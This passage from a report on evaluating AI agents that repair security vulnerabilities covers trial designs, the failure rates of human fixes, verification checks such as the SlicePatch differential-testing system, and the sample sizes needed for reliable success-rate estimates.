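The test uses new reports, whose fixes can't leak because nobody has written them yet. For a set period, the agent receives every report in order of arrival, with the same information as the engineer who handles it. False and duplicate reports are included, because patches for nonexistent flaws take up reviewers' time. The company merges none of the agent's patches.

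The harness stores the agent's patch before the engineer submits one, and the engineer doesn't see it. An engineer who saw the agent's patch might borrow from it, and the comparison would no longer show what engineers do on their own.

The agent's patch and the engineer's patch should go through the same checks and the same reviewers, in the same format and without names. Iannone and colleagues found that a false label alone changed some people's choices. The agent's first patch should be compared with the engineer's first draft, because a finished fix already reflects colleagues' comments. The company can also record the final versions to see how much review improves each patch.

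This stage also tests the company's checks. The company has to judge the agent's patches without reference fixes. Once the engineers finish their own fixes, the company can see how many bad patches its checks would have let through.

### Releasing reviewed patches gradually

In the last stage, the company uses the earlier results to decide in advance which kinds of flaws are eligible. It then randomly assigns each eligible report either to the agent, with an engineer reviewing the patch, or to an engineer, with a colleague reviewing it. Without random assignment, the agent would probably get the easier reports, and its patches would look safer than they are.

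Every patch goes first to a small share of machines, perhaps 1%, then to 10%, then to the rest. The company decides beforehand what will stop a release, such as a new vulnerability or a rise in failed requests. Removing a bad security patch restores the original flaw, so the company needs a temporary defense ready, such as turning off the affected feature. This stage should exclude flaws that attackers are already using, because a gradual release leaves most machines exposed for longer.

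Monitoring has to continue for most of a year. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 security fixes in the Linux kernel that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Developers corrected most of them after 50 to 200 days, and one after more than four years, so a one-month pilot would miss most such faults.

The company should also keep every exploit and rerun it on each later release, because a flaw can return even after a good patch. Stone (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, describes a flaw that developers completely patched in 2013 and attackers exploited in 2022.

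| What to record | Replay | Parallel trial | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes | Agent's patches that pass the checks and review | The same, for agent and engineer | Patches with no known fault when monitoring ends |
| Changed behavior | Differences from the engineers' fix | Differences from the old version, then from the engineers' fix | Failed requests, broken services, customer complaints |
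| Review hours | All patches, including rejected ones | The same, plus the engineers' writing time | The same, plus time spent on incidents |
| Reverts | Engineers' fixes only | Engineers' fixes only | Both kinds of patch |
| Flaws that return | Later exploits for the same flaw, run against both patches | The same | The same, plus repeat reports from users |

Review hours matter because reviewers are often in short supply. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* reports that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, prioritizing and patching them. Suppose an engineer needs six hours to fix a flaw, and half of the agent's patches are correct. If reviewing a patch takes two hours, 100 flaws require 200 hours of review, plus 300 hours for engineers to fix the remaining 50. The total is 500 hours, compared with 600 without the agent. If reviewing a patch takes three hours,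 the agent saves no time.

In general, an agent saves time only if

**review time per patch < share of correct patches × engineer's time per fix**

At the 26.0% success rate that Mierczuk and colleagues measured on complex flaws, automated repair would save time only if reviewing a patch took less than about a quarter of the time needed to write the fix. This assumes that reviewers always recognize a correct patch, and every bad patch they accept creates more work.

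### How often people's fixes fail

An agent's success rate means little without the engineers' rate on the same flaws, which the 1Password study didn't measure. Public records give a rough idea of how often human fixes are incomplete.

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) covers 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches. The US National Vulnerability Database linked 1,646 of them to several patches, often for a harmless reason, such as copying the fix to another branch. But in 641 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. Together, these cases make up about 3% of the 25,113 CVEs.

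In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) searched for later changes that completed a fix, whether or not the database listed them. They found that 476 of 8,100 patches (5.9%) needed one. For 84.6% of these, the public reports did not mention the later change, which probably explains why Qi and colleagues' count is lower. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 12%.

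All these figures are probably too low, because a fix counts as complete until someone notices a fault. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Node.js packages, reran published exploits on the versions that advisories listed as safe. The exploit still worked for 94 advisories. Some of these advisories may simply list the wrong version. But in two packages the exploit also worked on the newest release, and users downloaded each of those releases more than 500,000 times a week.

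Attackers look for such gaps. In a separate post, Stone (2022) examined the zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a fix exists) discovered in the first half of 2022. At least nine of them, or half, were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Because attackers had picked the patches that failed, this share doesn't measure how often patches fail overall.

A fair human baseline has to come from the parallel trial, where human and agent patches face the same checks. The 3% to 12% fault rate for human fixes isn't comparable with the roughly 41% of PatchBench tasks that the best agent failed, because the human fixes had already passed review and researchers counted only the faults that somebody later noticed. PatchBench's stricter checks would probably find more faults in human fixes too, and METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches they read.

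### Judging a patch without a reference fix

In the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide, Wheeler advises developers not to assume an AI fix is complete. No single check can show that a fix is complete, so a company needs several kinds.

Vendors have begun to build some of these checks into their tools. In the documentation for Codex Security, OpenAI describes a verification step that reruns the exploit, tries similar attacks that might bypass the patch, checks legitimate behavior and runs relevant project tests. A person then reviews what remains unproven before closing the case. A company evaluating the agent should also run its own checks, since a vendor's tool may miss the same problems as the agent.

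**Variants of the exploit** show whether a patch blocks more than the original attack. Woo and colleagues describe a flaw in Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, that let a crafted web address run commands. The first fix blocked a list of dangerous terms but didn't handle upper and lower case correctly, so attackers could still bypass it. A tester who varied the case would have found the problem. Testers can still miss an attack route that none of their variants uses.

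Comparing a program's outputs before and after a patch shows whether the patch changed normal behavior. Qi and colleagues give an example from the Linux kernel, where a developer added a check on network device names but misread the result of a function. The patched kernel rejected most valid names. Running a few ordinary names through both versions would have revealed the mistake.

Without a reference patch, however, the comparison treats the old program's output as correct. In the mruby case, it would have favored the agent's bad patch on inputs where the old program gave wrong results without an error, because only the developers' fix changed those results. Someone therefore has to decide whether each difference is a mistake or an improvement. The comparison also misses any behavior that the chosen inputs don't trigger.

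**Tests of dependent services** can catch damage outside the patched program. The company runs the tests of every service that calls the changed code, or replays recorded requests through the whole system. This could reveal errors like the wrong payslip amounts in the invented payroll example. These tests miss damage to services that have few tests, damage to programs that customers wrote, and errors in rare events that no recorded request includes, such as a year-end calculation.

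**Expert review** can catch a fix made in the wrong place, or similar code left unfixed. Liu and colleagues describe a kernel patch that corrected the same mistake in several file systems but missed one called tmpfs. A reviewer who knew the code could have asked where else the mistake occurred. But experts overlook things too. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, its author was almost always highly experienced, typically a founder or core developer. Two reviewers should therefore work independently, and the company should report the cases they can't agree on.

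Automatic vulnerability detectors are a poor substitute for these checks. Qi and colleagues tested seven on code from before and after the final fix, and each classified fewer than half of the cases correctly. They left out large language models, which might have seen the fixes in training, so current models could do better than these seven.

### SlicePatch: comparing two copies of a web application

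Some internal products have hardly any tests. Wang and Meng, in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, built a repair system called SlicePatch for this situation. It works on web applications written in PHP, many of which come without a usable test suite:

1. SlicePatch replays the exploit and records which code runs.
2. A language model picks the lines that are probably at fault, and SlicePatch keeps only the recorded code that can affect them.
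3. The model writes a patch, and SlicePatch replays the exploit.
4. If the exploit fails, SlicePatch runs the old and patched applications side by side for an hour and sends both the same requests, including variants of the attack.
5. SlicePatch rejects the patch if an attack succeeds, if PHP reports a new error, or if the two applications respond differently to a harmless request. The model then tries again with this feedback.

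SlicePatch's side-by-side comparison ignores details that change on every run, such as timestamps. Wang and Meng tested SlicePatch on 96 flaws in 12 applications and reviewed the successful patches by hand. With GPT-5, it fixed 91 (94.8%), compared with 80 without the side-by-side comparison. The flaws and their fixes were public, so memorization may have helped in both cases.

Across seven models, replaying the exploit caught 64.3% of the failed patches, and the comparison caught the other 35.7%. The 35.7% is a share of all failed patches, most of which never blocked the exploit, although Wang and Meng describe it as over a third of seemingly correct patches. Among patches that did block the exploit, the comparison rejected about 36% of GPT-5's (52 of 143) and about 82% across all seven models. Repeated attempts at the same hard flaws probably raised the 82% figure.

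The comparison wrongly rejected correct patches for two flaws because some test requests changed permissions or database settings in one copy of the application but not the other. Restoring the database between requests could prevent this, but Wang and Meng considered it too slow. The comparison also accepted a patch for Piwigo, a photo gallery, that contained a syntax error and broke the login. The fuzzer spent the whole hour trying to log in, so it found no successful attack. Wang and Meng have since corrected this. A company's harness should count a pass only if the test requests reached the patched code.

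SlicePatch covers three kinds of flaws, which let an attacker insert database commands, scripts that run in other users' browsers, or system commands. Like PatchBench, it doesn't cover missing permission checks.

The results also depended heavily on how much code the model received. When Wang and Meng gave GPT-5 the complete application instead of the selected parts, it fixed only 26 of the 96 flaws. In 50 of the failures, the code exceeded the model's input limit. An agent that opens files one at a time would avoid that limit, so a company should test the setup it plans to use.

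### How many vulnerabilities a test needs

Even with perfect checks, a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. For a success rate p measured on n independent flaws, the usual 95% margin is

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

Codex solved 59.2% of 213 PatchBench tasks, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points, or a range of roughly 53% to 66%. A company needs about 385 flaws to get a margin of 5 points when the fix rate is near 50%. With 100 flaws, the margin is about 10 points, which is enough to distinguish an agent that fixes 30% from one that fixes 60%, but not two agents that are 5 points apart.

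Testing the agent and the engineers on the same flaws makes the comparison more precise and removes the risk that one side gets easier flaws. Suppose that on 200 reports both are right 90 times, only the engineer is right 50 times, only the agent 20 times, and neither 40 times. The engineers' rate is 70% and the agent's is 55%. The margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 8 points, compared with more than 9 if each had worked on a separate set of 200.

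A test needs many patches to rule out rare harm. If a company releases 300 patches and none causes harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harmful patches is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of patches. At a true rate of 1%, all 300 patches would be harmless only about 5% of the time. The calculation covers only harm that someone notices, so the result also depends on how long the company monitors the patches.

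Repeated attempts on the same flaw add less information than new flaws, because an agent that fails once is likely to fail again. If there are n attempts in total and m per flaw, the effective sample size is

**n/(1 + (m − 1)r)**

Here r is the correlation between the results of two attempts on the same flaw. It is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if every attempt on a flaw has the same result.

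The 1Password study graded 6,080 patches for six flaws, or about 1,013 per flaw. If r is 0.2, which is an assumption, the effective sample is

**6,080/(1 + 1,012 × 0.2) ≈ 30**

The margin around the 26.0% is then about 16 points, instead of the 1 point that 6,080 independent flaws would give. With r at 0.5, the effective sample would be 12. These figures are rough because six flaws are too few for the formula to be reliable.

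More attempts at the same flaws would hardly help, because the effective sample can't exceed the number of flaws divided by r, a limit of 30 here. Three attempts at each of 100 flaws would give an effective sample of about 214 with only 300 patches.

Flaws in the same component can also resemble one another. If a sample has 400 flaws, 20 from each of 20 components, and the correlation within each component is 0.1, it provides about as much information as 138 independent flaws. A company should therefore sample from many components, even if one of them has most of the convenient cases.

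### Secrecy, cost and new models

If a company keeps its flaws and code secret, outsiders can't check its results. A third party could hold private test sets from several companies and run the agents inside each company's network. It should publish only the success rates, the sample sizes, the reasons for leaving cases out, and the mix of languages, flaw types and fix sizes. Readers would need the mix to compare the private tasks with public ones. Scale AI's private coding set shows that such an arrangement is possible, though Scale has published few of those details.

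Having a third party run the test at companies that volunteer would solve only part of the problem. Companies with orderly code are more likely to volunteer, and a third party that depends on AI companies for its income has a conflict of interest. The model's provider must also agree not to keep or train on what the agent sends it, since one run could otherwise contaminate the next.

Model fees are a small part of the cost. SlicePatch averaged $0.72 per flaw, and even at PatchBench's limit of $5 per flaw, an agent could attempt 385 flaws for less than $2,000. Reviewers' time costs far more. After the AIxCC final, one person needed a week to review Claude Code's patches for 63 flaws. At that pace, 385 flaws would take one reviewer about six weeks per agent, and unfamiliar or larger systems could take longer. Engineers would also have to rebuild the old versions.

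Reviewing a random sample reduces this work. If 300 patches pass the automatic checks and reviewers judge 70 out of a random 100 to be correct, the company can estimate that about 210 of the 300 are correct, though with a wider margin of error than if they reviewed all 300. The company can run the repair systems with OSS-CRS, free software that OpenSSF now hosts. It runs several systems together and limits the computing power and model fees that each one uses. OSS-CRS works directly with projects compatible with OSS-Fuzz, so many companies would have to prepare their code first.

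A new model may arrive before the trial ends, because the company monitors patches for 200 days and some models are current for less time than that. The company can ask the provider to keep the old version available. It can also rerun the replay with the new model, which takes days instead of months, and have both models work on new reports for a while. If the new model does worse on any important kind of flaw, the company should move those flaws back to the parallel trial before it releases more patches.

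Each rerun makes the replay set a little less useful, because engineers who keep adjusting the agent's instructions until its score rises may fit them to those particular flaws. The company should set aside some flaws that nobody uses for adjustments, and add newly fixed ones from the parallel trial every few months.
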